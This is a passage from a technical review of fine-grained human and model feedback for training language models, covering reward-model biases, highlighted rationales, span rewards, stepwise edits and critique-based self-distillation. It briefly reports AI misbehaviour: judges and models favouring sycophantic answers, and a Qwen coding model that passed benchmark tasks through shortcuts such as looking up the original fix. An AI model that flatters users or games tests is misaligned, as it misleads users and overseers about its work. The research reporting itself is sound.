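The method increased disagreement between the reward models and people on two features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, because the models hadn't favored these features more than people did. Training them to penalize lists moved them away from what people wanted. A developer therefore needs to measure people's preferences on controlled pairs before using this method, since people may like a feature that looks superficial.

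Movva and colleagues corrected labels directly. In Chatbot Arena, they found pairs in which one answer refused a harmful request and the other complied, and reversed the label on up to 1,000 of them. A reward model trained on the original data picked the safe answer only 8.9% of the time on a safety test where guessing would give 25%. When trained on the corrected data, it scored 46.2%, with no detectable loss on other tests.

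The correction worked, but it replaced the raters' judgment with the researchers'. That is reasonable if raters are supposed to apply a company's safety policy, but it would defeat the purpose if they were supposed to represent the public. Researchers therefore have to answer Coyne's question about the raters' role before deciding whether to correct their labels.

### Using language models as raters

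Language models can compare answers more cheaply than people, and developers can give them detailed principles to follow. But using them doesn't necessarily remove human biases, and the models may have stronger ones. In the controlled pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the three commercial language models chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The models also favored vague answers much more than people did.

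The principles used for grading can themselves encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favor sycophancy. For each value, a language model wrote one set of grading criteria that emphasised it and one that suppressed it. They then trained a small chat model with GRPO on scores from these criteria. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with criteria that emphasised the values.

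The effect is modest and was found in one small model, and the researchers chose the values because they might cause it. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions. The experiment still shows that sycophancy can come from an apparently harmless instruction to be supportive, without any human rater rewarding it.

Written criteria may also miss some of what people value, as they did for short stories and academic papers. Spangher and colleagues report that emphasizing stated criteria more in a preference model made it lose more of the preferences those criteria missed. Language models are probably most useful as raters where the criteria are clear and a program can check much of the work, and least useful where disagreements are mainly about taste.

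### When style is what people want

Not every preference for style is a bias. Lists can make an answer easier to scan, and people chose them even when researchers kept the content as similar as they could. In Community Alignment, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's win rate by 48 percentage points. A developer who removed this preference would make the chatbot worse for most of those raters.

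Pairs of answers that differ in only one feature help distinguish a real preference for that feature from a spurious one. If people still prefer a layout when the answers are otherwise identical, they probably care about the layout or something it does for them. If the preference disappears, it may have been due to another feature. The preference for lists looks real by this test, while the reward models' preference for jargon doesn't.

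People also differ in what they prefer. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the raters in Community Alignment prefer paragraphs to lists, though raters on average strongly prefer lists. If a single reward model were trained on everyone's choices, a chat model trained with it would give this minority more lists than they want. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* similarly says that one default personality can't suit the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week.

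A reward model can adapt to each person, but this could also teach a chatbot to repeat people's political opinions back to them. Movva and colleagues therefore adapted only the weight on paragraphs and lists. With 16 conversations from each rater, this raised the AUC for predicting that rater's other choices by up to 0.011. The improvement is small, but the developer knows exactly which feature's weight differs between raters.

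Even when a label reflects a real preference, it doesn't record which kinds of writing that preference applies to. Someone who likes bullet points in a packing list may not want them in a letter of condolence, and a reward model can learn the difference only if raters have judged both kinds of writing.

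## Marked passages in a model's answers

A rater who prefers one long answer to another may have reacted to a single sentence, but the label applies to each answer as a whole. If the rater also highlights that sentence, the feedback shows which part mattered. Researchers first tried this with programs that classify texts, which is easier than writing them.

### Highlighted evidence in film reviews

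Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, trained a program to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. They described the difficulty of this task as credit assignment, since any of the hundreds of words in a review could be the reason for its label. One of the researchers therefore highlighted phrases in 1,800 reviews that would persuade someone to see or avoid the film, about eight or nine per review. They called these phrases rationales.

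The program gave each word a weight and added up the weights of the words in a review, with a high total meaning a favourable review. For each highlighted phrase, the researchers made a copy of the review without it. Training then pushed the program to be less confident about the copy. For a favourable review,

$$w\cdot x - w\cdot v \ge \mu,$$

where $x$ lists the words in the original, $v$ lists those in the copy, $w$ holds the weights and $\mu$ is the required difference.

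Suppose the highlighted phrase is "the romance was enchanting". The words "the" and "was" almost certainly appear elsewhere in the review, so the two lists differ only in "romance" and "enchanting". The weights on those two words must then add up to at least a certain amount. The highlight narrows hundreds of candidates to two, but it doesn't help the learner choose between them.

With 1,600 training reviews, the rationales raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removed about a third of the errors. When only half of the reviews had highlights, accuracy still reached 91.7%. The unmarked text was also useful, since a program trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained on everything else.

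Highlighting roughly doubled the time per review for three of the four annotators timed, and it slowed the fourth much more. An annotator could have used that time to label more reviews. As a rough comparison, 800 reviews with highlights gave 89.3% accuracy and 1,600 without them gave 88.5%, so highlighting was at least about as good a use of the time, though the gap is small.

### Rewards for each kind of error

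A program that writes needs a way to turn marks into rewards so that it can change what it produces. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) built one for a model that answered questions from supplied passages, described in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Workers marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and text that was false or unsupported by the passages. They also noted when an answer left out information, which they could judge only from the whole answer.

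The researchers trained a separate reward model for each of these three categories. The first scored every sub-sentence (a piece of a sentence between commas or semicolons), the second every sentence, and the third the complete answer. Apart from a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the reward at token $t$ was

$$r_t = \sum_k\sum_j \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\,w_k\,R_k(x,y,j).$$

Here $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives to segment $j$, and $w_k$ is that category's weight. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at the segment's last token, $T_j^k$, and 0 elsewhere. This reward depends on $t$, whereas ordinary preference training gives one reward for the whole answer.

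Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model wrongly writes that water takes longer to boil there, then correctly adds that it boils at a lower temperature. The first sentence gets +0.3 for relevance and -0.5 for factuality, and the second gets +0.3 and +0.5. An ordinary reward model might give the whole answer -0.35, which would also discourage the true sentence.

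In a comparison on 200 questions, people preferred this method's answers 61 times and those from ordinary preference training 49 times, with ties in the rest. Tossing a coin for each decided case would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. The evidence that the method's answers are more complete is stronger, with 39 wins to 19. Workers also found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text in them. Both kinds of feedback took about six minutes per question.

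Part of the advantage may come from asking people easier questions. The completeness model correctly predicted which of two answers was more complete 70.9% of the time, while the ordinary reward model correctly predicted people's overall preferences only 57.2% of the time, so its scores gave the learner weak guidance.

Separate rewards also exposed conflicts between features. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, answers became about three-quarters longer because the model copied long stretches from the passages. Without the factuality reward, it answered directly and made things up. A developer using this method must choose the weights $w_k$ instead of having a reward model learn them from votes.

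### Rewriting one marked fault at a time

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) used marked passages to produce better answers for the model to learn from. Four annotators read pairs of long answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, gave to demanding questions about a document. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons such as "too wordy" or "lacks depth or useful detail", and then chose the better answer. The dataset has 277 marked answers, with 1,303 disliked spans and 145 liked ones.

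One question in the study was about a review of a restaurant called Nacho Daddy and what the reviewer had expected. The model's answer opened with a remark on the reviewer's disappointment and a sentence saying that closer analysis would reveal the reviewer's expectations. Later, it mentioned only briefly that the reviewer wanted generous toppings. Both passages changed in the final version. Suppose an annotator had marked only these two passages, the first as too wordy and the second as lacking depth.

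The original answer is $a^0$. The same Llama model receives this answer, the document and all the annotator's marks and reasons, and fixes the faults one at a time. It first deletes the announcement, giving $a^1$, then expands the remark about toppings to explain that diners want each chip well covered, giving $a^2$. This produces two training pairs, in which $a^1$ beats $a^0$ and $a^2$ beats $a^1$. The rest of the answer is the same in both versions of a pair, so the learner can't attribute the win to its layout or politeness.

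A common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. It puts the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^1\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^0\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^0\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts. Text before the edit contributes equally to both fractions and cancels out. Text after it nearly cancels, since the words are the same but follow a slightly different passage. Most of the pressure therefore falls on the edit.

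This formula depends only on the gap between the two versions, so a model can widen the gap while making both versions less likely. CH-Wang and colleagues found that DPO could ruin the model when they trained it on stepwise edits. For all the methods that used edits, they chose APO-down, a variant that suits pairs that are nearly alike.

Annotators took 455 seconds per pair of answers when they marked passages, ticked reasons and chose between them, compared with 419 seconds when they only chose. This 9% increase is far smaller than the one for the film reviews, probably because comparing two long answers to a hard question already requires careful reading.

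### How large the gain was

The researchers then had people compare the resulting models' answers to 40 new questions. They summarised the 263 judgments as Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Each interval in the table is for the difference between that model and the one trained on all the stepwise edits.

| Training data | Elo from human judgments | 95% interval for the difference |
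|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 | -305 to -71 |
| Final answers only, as examples to imitate | 1377 | -310 to -70 |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 1465 | -247 to -4 |
| First edit of each answer | 1525 | -183 to +52 |
| Original answer against full rewrite | 1612 | -155 to +52 |
| Stepwise edits, reduced to 277 pairs | 1620 | -120 to +105 |
| All 1,303 stepwise edits | 1634 | |

A lead of $d$ Elo points corresponds to a win rate of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$. In people's judgments, stepwise edits lead ordinary preference pairs by 169 points, a win rate of about 73%. The interval runs from 4 to 247 points, or win rates of 51% to 81%, so these judgments only weakly support the claim that stepwise edits beat ordinary pairs. In 2,898 comparisons by an automated judge on 138 questions, the lead was between 207 and 291 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

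Stepwise edits did not clearly beat full rewrites. Their 22-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 53%, and the intervals from both the human and automated judgments include zero. Stepwise edits clearly beat training on the first edit alone in the automated judgments, but not in the human ones. Reducing the stepwise edits to 277 pairs hardly changed the score, so the method's success doesn't seem to depend on having more pairs.

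### Marking without correcting

This experiment can't isolate the effect of marking, because every pair built from a mark also included a corrected passage. A child who says "goed" and hears "went" gets the same combination, and according to Saxton's contrast theory, much of the effect comes from the correct form.

The model rewrote its own answers, so the corrections didn't come from a better writer. But models can often improve a draft when asked to, and CH-Wang and colleagues didn't test Llama revising its answers without human marks. A comparison with randomly placed marks would also be useful. If either version scored close to 1634, the human marks would explain little of the improvement.

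A model trained to imitate the corrected answers did no better than the original, scoring 1377 against 1383. The benefit seems to require training on the contrast between a faulty passage and its replacement. It is still unclear whether a person had to find the fault.

An earlier experiment on translation separated the two kinds of feedback. In *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020), ten people reviewed machine translations of TED talks from English into German. They marked the wrong words in some sentences and corrected others. Correcting took about five times as long as marking. The researchers then trained the translation model on roughly 1,000 sentences of each kind. For marked sentences, they raised the probability of the unmarked words and lowered that of the marked ones.

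The original model scored 23.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Training on either marks or corrections raised this to 24.6, while training on random marks raised it only to 24.1. Corrections did slightly better on another measure. A model can therefore learn something from marks without a corrected version, at least in translation.

However, where the marks were placed may not have mattered much. When the researchers replaced the marks in each sentence with one number for how much of it was wrong, the model still scored 24.5. The model scored lower with random marks, but those also removed the information about how much of each sentence was wrong, so this comparison doesn't test location alone.

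Marks alone also don't show the model being trained which part of a marked span is at fault. Suppose a model gives the capital of Chile as "Buenos Aires", and an annotator marks both words. The model had given "Buenos" a probability of 0.2 and, having written it, "Aires" a probability of 0.9. A standard penalty for each marked token is $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This penalty lowers the token's raw score (the number that the model converts into a probability) by an amount proportional to $p$, so it pushes "Aires" down more than four times as hard as "Buenos", even though the mistake was starting on the wrong city.

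*Learning from others' mistakes* (2024) applies the penalty to the probability of the whole span instead:

$$-\log\Big(1 - \prod_{t\in\text{span}} p_t\Big).$$

The probability of the span is $0.2\times0.9 = 0.18$, and the push on each token is now proportional to $1-p_t$. That is 0.8 for "Buenos" and 0.1 for "Aires", so most of the change goes to "Buenos", the word the model was less sure of. This only works when the faulty word has a lower probability than the words around it. If the model had given a high probability to the first word of the wrong city and a low probability to a harmless word after it, the penalty would mostly fall on the harmless word.

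### Why annotators mark different passages

CH-Wang and colleagues had all their annotators judge the same 100 items. The annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better, with a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If each answer in a pair was equally likely to win, that kappa means two annotators would agree about 73% of the time. Their agreement on the exact spans and the reasons for marking them was negligible.

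The researchers attribute this to incomplete marking. They hadn't told annotators to mark every fault, so an annotator who skipped a passage might still have agreed with someone else's complaint about it. Annotators with the same complaint can also highlight different amounts of text, such as a single word or the whole clause around it. Choosing between two answers leaves much less room for such differences because there are only two possible results.

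Annotators who agree completely about an answer can still mark different passages if each marks only some of the faults. Suppose an answer has ten faults that everyone would recognise, and each annotator marks five at random. On average, two annotators will share half their marks. If they choose the same boundaries for one in five of the shared faults, only one mark in ten will match exactly.

The film reviews fit this explanation well. Zaidan and colleagues told annotators they needn't mark everything, and counted two highlights as matching if they overlapped at all. The least thorough annotator marked about five phrases per review, and the most thorough marked about 11. The most thorough annotator matched 80% of the least thorough one's phrases, but the least thorough matched only 40% of the other's. Such a lopsided result would be less likely if the annotators had disagreed about what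 counted as evidence.

Using larger units reduces the effect of disagreements about boundaries. Wu and colleagues' workers seldom agreed on exact boundaries, but two of them agreed on whether a sub-sentence contained irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text 83% of the time. Chance agreement would have been about 50%, because around half the sub-sentences in the training data had this kind of error. For factual errors in whole sentences, agreement was 92%.

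Some of the disagreement between annotators is probably noise. Kreutzer and colleagues compared only the share of words marked in each sentence, which removes most of the effect of where each mark starts and ends. Agreement between annotators was still only 0.20 on a scale like kappa, compared with 0.54 for corrections. When the same people marked the same sentences again within a few hours, their agreement with themselves was 0.52, and differences in taste between people can't explain those changes.

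CH-Wang and colleagues treat the variation in their data as information about how people's preferences vary. They could test this interpretation by showing annotators one another's marks and asking whether they agree. If most accept the marks, the first round was incomplete. If most reject them, a model trained on the marks will learn some complaints that few readers share, much as preference labels can pass on raters' biases.

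Whether unmarked text is actually free of errors matters more for some training methods than for others. Kreutzer and colleagues' method counts an unmarked word as correct and makes it more likely. Wu and colleagues' reward models also learn to treat most unmarked text as free of errors, so both methods reward faults that annotators overlooked. Both sides of a stepwise pair contain the same unmarked text, so an overlooked fault gets almost no reward or penalty. The stepwise method can therefore make good use of an annotator who points out only the worst passages.

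### Labels from a user's next message

People who use a coding agent, a program that edits and runs software on request, rarely highlight anything, but they often react to its work in their next message. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes how to turn these reactions into labels. The data came from senior Alibaba engineers who used a coding assistant in their daily work.

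A "span" is everything the agent did in response to one request, which can include many commands and edits. A language model read the engineer's next message and labelled the span positive, negative or neutral. For example, "no, revert it" makes the previous span negative. The language model had to quote the words that justified each label and choose neutral when in doubt. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, perhaps because satisfied engineers usually move on to the next task.

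The training method, Span-KTO, doesn't need pairs of answers. For each positive or negative span $S_k$, it first measures how much more likely the span has become since training began:

$$r_k = \sum_{t\in S_k}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

It then subtracts a running average of this quantity over recent spans, $z_{\text{ref}}$, and computes the loss

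$$\ell(S_k) = \begin{cases} -\lambda_w\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_k - z_{\text{ref}})\big) & \text{if the span is positive,}\\[2pt] -\lambda_l\,\sigma\big(-\beta(r_k - z_{\text{ref}})\big) & \text{if it is negative.}\end{cases}$$

The constants $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ set how much praise and criticism count. Minimising the loss makes positive spans more likely and negative ones less likely. This effect weakens once a span is far from the average, because $\sigma$ flattens at both ends. On neutral spans, the model learns to reproduce the text, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

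Training pushes every token in a span equally, since $r_k$ is a plain sum. If an agent made 20 sensible edits and one bad one before the engineer objected, training makes all 21 less likely. The labels locate the problem within one request rather than a whole session, but a highlighted phrase would locate it much more precisely.

The Qwen team compared Span-KTO with ordinary fine-tuning on the same sessions and with a reweighted version of fine-tuning that gave tokens in positive spans a weight of 1.2 and those in negative spans a weight of 0.8. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, ordinary fine-tuning solved 54.2% of tasks, reweighting about 55.2% and Span-KTO 59.8%. On an internal benchmark, ordinary fine-tuning solved 14.8% and Span-KTO 28.1%. Span-KTO scored highest on all five benchmarks, though on one that tests whether agents follow instructions, it beat reweighting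 by only 67.4% to 67.0%.

Dropping the negative spans altogether lowered the average over three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, presumably because work that an engineer rejected still contains plenty of good code. Span-KTO also lowers the probability of that code, yet it did better, possibly because this downward push fades while the engineers' objections still steer the model away from what went wrong.

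The contribution of the localised labels is somewhat uncertain because Span-KTO changes both the labels and the loss. Training with the same loss but one label per session would separate their effects. Solving more tasks also doesn't always mean better work. Elsewhere in the report, a version of another Qwen model trained without monitoring passed 41% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks while using shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix.

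## Step-by-step critiques of a model's mathematical reasoning

Mathematical solutions come in steps, so a teacher can judge each step without first deciding how to divide the solution. The steps also depend on one another. If a model makes a mistake in its fourth step, the later steps may follow logically from that mistake and still be false. The first error is therefore usually the most useful one for a teacher to point out.

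### Grading steps or final answers

Process supervision is feedback on each step of a solution, while outcome supervision is feedback on the final answer alone. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared the two on school-level word problems. Final answers were about equally accurate with both, and outcome supervision needed fewer labels. But getting the steps right as well required feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps in solutions to harder problems. A reward model trained on these judgments was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on final answers.

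Final answers still became the usual basis for training models to reason, probably in large part because they take less work to check. Shen and colleagues note that a reward model for steps requires either people to label the steps or many extra attempts that continue from a given step to see how often it leads to the right answer. A program can check a final number with very little computation, and the 2022 results suggest that this is often enough if a developer only wants accurate answers. Checking only the answer doesn't ensure sound reasoning, because a model that reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out gets the full reward.

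### One advantage for each attempt

GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem, is a standard way to train on such checks. Attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma(r)},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma(r)$ is its standard deviation.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Every token of a correct attempt gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433$, or about +1.73, and every token of a wrong attempt gets $-0.25/0.433$, or about -0.58. If a wrong attempt has four correct steps before its first error, training makes those four steps less likely too.

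Dividing by the standard deviation makes a rare success count for more. If one attempt in eight is correct, its tokens get an advantage of +2.65 and the others' tokens get -0.38. But if all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. This is common on hard problems. A model that solves a problem once in 16 attempts on average will fail all eight about 60% of the time. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, point out that the model most needs guidance on these problems.

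### Scoring an attempt with the feedback in view

Self-distillation gives each token its own advantage. A model, called the student, attempts a problem having seen only the question. The same model then acts as its own teacher. It reads the attempt again with some feedback $c$ added to the question, and computes how likely it would have been to write each token if it had seen the feedback first. The teacher writes nothing new at this stage. The advantage of token $y_t$ is

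$$A_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Suppose the feedback raises the student's probability for one token from 0.40 to 0.44. The token's advantage is $\log(0.44/0.40)$, or about +0.10. If the feedback lowers another token's probability from 0.60 to 0.05, that token's advantage is about -2.48. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so that the model later writes as if it had seen the feedback. This works even when every attempt has failed, because the advantages don't depend on comparing attempts.

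The formula measures how much the feedback changes the model's expectation of a token. True credit would measure how much the token changes the chance of a right answer. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, describe a case where the two agree. Let $q_1(v)$ be the probability of token $v$ at some point in attempts that go on to succeed, and $q_0(v)$ its probability in attempts that go on to fail. Bayes' rule then gives

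$$\log\frac{q_1(v)}{q_0(v)} = \operatorname{logit} P(\text{success} \mid v) - \operatorname{logit} P(\text{success}), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A token that raises the chance of success from 50% to 80% would score $\log 4$, or about +1.39. But a model that reads a written critique does not compute $q_1$ or $q_0$. The critique's wording, layout or length may change the model's probabilities, so only experiments can show whether the resulting advantages are a good substitute for credit.

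### Three kinds of feedback compared

In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (June 2026), Kara and Ersoy tested how the form of feedback affects what a model learns. Their solver was Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. They selected 312 mathematics problems that it had solved in fewer than five of 16 attempts, and used 282 for training and 30 for testing.

They trained the solver in three ways. The first was GRPO, with a reward for a correct final answer. The second was self-distillation, in which the teacher saw a correct reference solution. In the third, a larger model, QwQ-32B, critiqued each attempt by following the solver's own steps, and the teacher saw this critique instead of the reference solution. After training, each version of the solver answered every test problem 12 times. The table gives the results as percentages.

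| Training signal | Average accuracy | Most common answer is right | At least one of 12 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer right or wrong | 19.72 | 26.67 | 76.67 |
| Reference solution | 30.56 | 43.33 | 86.67 |
| Critique aligned to the solver's steps | 35.83 | 56.67 | 90.00 |

Both kinds of self-distillation beat GRPO, and the aligned critique did best on all three measures. The critique's advantage over the reference solution needs explaining, since the reference solution was also correct and complete.

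### Why a correct solution can penalise correct steps

There are many ways to write a correct solution. Suppose the solver begins a step with "Subtract 3 from both sides", where the reference solution has "Rearranging, we get". Because the teacher sees the reference, it assigns a higher probability to wording like "Rearranging", so "Subtract" gets a negative advantage even though it is correct. Kara and Ersoy show a solution with a correct final answer in which nearly all the tokens received negative advantages for this reason.

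The mistakes in a wrong attempt also get negative advantages, but they are hard to distinguish from differences in style. If 200 correct tokens each get -0.1 for their style, their total is -20, compared with -2.48 for the one wrong token in the example above. The model then learns to imitate the reference's phrasing along with its mathematics.

A critique avoids this problem if it repeats the solver's correct steps word for word. If the critique contains "Subtract 3 from both sides", the teacher assigns a high probability to the same words in the attempt. The advantage is then positive for the correct steps and turns sharply negative at the error, where the attempt diverges from the critique.

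The critic must not copy the mistake as well. When it quoted the whole attempt and added a correction at the end, the advantages were overwhelmingly positive, even for the wrong step. The advantages were mostly negative when it wrote that a correct solution was correct without repeating it. The table below illustrates the pattern with invented probabilities for a correct token that the student gave 0.40 and a wrong one that it gave 0.60.

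| Feedback | Correct token | Wrong token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution in other words | 0.10 (advantage -1.39) | 0.05 (-2.48) |
| Copy of the whole attempt, then a correction | 0.90 (+0.81) | 0.85 (+0.35) |
| Copy of the correct steps, with the wrong step replaced | 0.90 (+0.81) | 0.05 (-2.48) |

Kara and Ersoy suggest that induction heads cause this. These components of a language model continue repeated text. If B followed A earlier, they make B more likely when A appears again. Kara and Ersoy didn't test this directly, for example by disabling the heads, but the explanation fits all the patterns they found. A good critique of this kind resembles a parent's recast, which keeps most of the child's sentence and replaces the part that was wrong.

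The method helps less when an attempt contains little worth keeping. In one example, the solver guessed at values until it reached its length limit. The critic wrote an entirely new solution, and the advantages looked much like those from a reference solution.

### How much the experiment establishes

The test had only 30 problems, so some of the differences are very small. On the last measure, the aligned critique scored 90.00% and the reference solution 86.67%, a difference of one problem. When scored on the most common answer, the aligned critique got 17 problems right and the reference solution got 13.

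Kara and Ersoy also saved each model every ten training steps and reported its best score on each measure, selected using the same 30 problems. This makes every method look better than it would on new problems, and probably inflates the results most for methods whose scores fluctuate most. The aligned critique's best average accuracy was 16 points above GRPO's best, but the researchers put the gap at around eight points at the end of training. Their results table omits the original model's score, so it is unclear how much GRPO itself improved the solver.

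Kara and Ersoy also chose hard problems to suit self-distillation, since GRPO often gets eight wrong attempts on such problems and learns nothing. They acknowledge that their results may not carry over to other datasets or other pairs of solver and critic.

The critic was about 19 times the size of the solver, saw the reference solution, and wrote out the corrected steps. Some of the gain over GRPO must come from this extra information. The comparison with the reference solution is fairer, because both teachers saw a full correct solution. A stricter test would show the teacher a critique of a different attempt at the same problem, which would keep the critic's knowledge but remove the alignment between the critique and the solver's attempt.

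The critic's judgments can also be wrong. In one printed example, the problem is to find how many solutions the equation $2x + 3y = 763$ has. The solver looked for integer solutions and correctly found infinitely many. The answer key gives 127 because it counts only solutions in which neither number is negative, a condition missing from the question. The critic therefore marked a correct step as an error.

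In the other printed example, the solver had to find every function that satisfies

$$f(2m+2n) = f(m)^{2021} f(n)^{2021}.$$

The model reached the right answer, $f(n) = 1$, but its argument that there are no other solutions is invalid. It claims that the logarithm of any other solution would have to be a multiple of $\log_2 n$, but this doesn't follow, and such a function wouldn't satisfy the equation either. The critic marked every step correct, and the text it copied gave the invalid argument positive advantages. Two examples don't show how often this happens, but they show that the advantages reflect what the critic copied, whether or not it was sound.

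### Finding the error before scoring it

In October 2026, Maniparambil and colleagues tested whether the advantages change at errors, using the same 1.7-billion-parameter solver and two larger models on logic puzzles and mathematics problems. A language model located the errors in each wrong attempt, and the researchers kept only the errors that both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted. For the two larger solvers, Claude Sonnet 5 had also located the errors, so one of the two checks was not independent.

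They then compared how the teacher's probabilities changed just after the first error with how they changed at places in the same attempt where nothing had gone wrong. To remove the effect of simply being given a solution, they subtracted the change caused by a solution to a different problem. The table gives the range, in standard deviations, for the small solver over three sets of problems.

| Feedback in the teacher's view | Strength of reaction after the error | Change in support for what the solver wrote |
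|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | -0.17 to +0.14 | -0.14 to +0.17 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 to +0.99 | -0.90 to -0.54 |
| Critique by the solver itself | +0.16 to +0.25 | -0.14 to -0.07 |

A useful teacher should react more strongly after an error and give less support to what the solver wrote there. A teacher that read GPT-5.2's critique did both, but one that read the reference solution did neither reliably. The critics had also seen the reference solution, so they had no more information about the right answer than the teacher that read it.

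The researchers argue that finding an error takes reasoning, because it means comparing the attempt with the solution until you find where the attempt fails. A model that only computes probabilities for existing text can't do this. When the small solver could write a critique first, it located a real error to within five sentences in about a fifth of its wrong attempts. GPT-5.2 did so in 57% to 67%.

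These critiques quoted the wrong sentence and explained the mistake. This is compatible with Kara and Ersoy's warning against copying mistakes, because Maniparambil and colleagues measured what happened after the faulty sentence, not within it. A quotation could make the teacher predict both the mistake and the solver noticing it. The teacher did become more likely to continue with words such as "Wait" or "But". When the researchers kept only the quotations, the teacher still reacted at the right place but corrected much less. With a larger teacher, quotations alone could increase support for what the solver had written, as Kara and Ersoy's account would predict.

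In a training experiment on 320 logic puzzles, adding a signal from critiques led to better results on puzzles unlike those in training than either GRPO alone or self-distillation with the reference solution. The solver's own critiques produced most of the gain that GPT-5.2's critiques did. These results support Kara and Ersoy's ranking, but the experiment was again small, and the critics had the reference solution.

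### A critique that made training worse

Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite in August 2026. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on mathematics problems and tested it on the 2025 AIME, an American competition. A stronger model read each attempt and wrote two explanations, one helpful and one plausible but wrong. Each token's score was the difference between its log-probability given the helpful explanation and its log-probability given the wrong one.

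With a reward for the final answer alone, the model reached 64.2% accuracy. When the researchers added the token scores to this reward, in five different ways, accuracy was between 24.2% and 33.9%. The average token score distinguished correct attempts from wrong ones no better than chance (AUC 0.505). The judge could pick the better of two solutions about 94% of the time, but that information was lost when the researchers used the smaller model's probabilities to turn the judge's explanations into scores.

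This experiment differs from Kara and Ersoy's. The helpful explanations hid some numbers so that the model couldn't just copy them, and often included advice on formatting. The wrong explanations stated their numbers in full. The two texts therefore differed in ways unrelated to mathematics, and the helpful one did not repeat the solver's correct steps. Kara and Ersoy's account would predict poor token scores in this case, but the result is still strong evidence against assuming that a good critic is enough.

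Nguyen and colleagues also report a success with Qwen3-8B, which they trained on biology questions while showing the teacher only the correct answer. Its accuracy rose from 31.5% to 58.3%, and from 26.3% to 54.3% in a version that reasoned at length first. In these runs the token scores did distinguish correct attempts from wrong ones, with AUCs of 0.924 and 0.813. The researchers recommend checking this before training. The check takes little compute, and scores that don't separate good attempts from bad ones are unlikely to identify the good tokens within an attempt.

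### Credit for words that would suit any problem

A token can also get credit for fitting the feedback in a way that has little to do with the problem. In a programming example from Shen and colleagues, the teacher rewarded "import" and "To solve this problem efficiently" about as strongly as the choice of algorithm, although the first two could begin the answer to almost any question.

Their test is to put a different problem $x'$ in front of the same answer and feedback. If the teacher still expects a token, the token is generic. Their method, CREDIT, changes the advantage to

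$$A_t - \lambda \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x', c, y_{<t}),$$

with $\lambda = 0.1$ in the experiments. The second term is a bonus for words that would be surprising under the other problem. If "import" has a probability of 0.9 under that problem, its bonus is only about 0.01. If "swap" has a probability of 0.001, its bonus is about 0.69. In the programming example, the correction reinforced words specific to the problem and discouraged "median", which belonged to the wrong algorithm.

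CREDIT had the best overall results on programming, science and tool-use tests, but it added little where ordinary self-distillation already worked well. So generic credit seems to waste some of the training signal but leave it useful.

Kara and Ersoy's critiques probably have this problem too. Their method separates correct steps from incorrect ones, but it doesn't identify which words in a correct step mattered. Because the critic copies whole steps, "Let's try" can get as much credit as the key substitution.

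### Credit with the wrong sign

A more serious error is to reward a token that should be discouraged. *AVSD* (2026) describes how this can happen when the teacher is given only one kind of feedback, since it may favour a token because of information the student won't have. The paper proposes combining several kinds, such as a full solution, part of a solution and the final answer.

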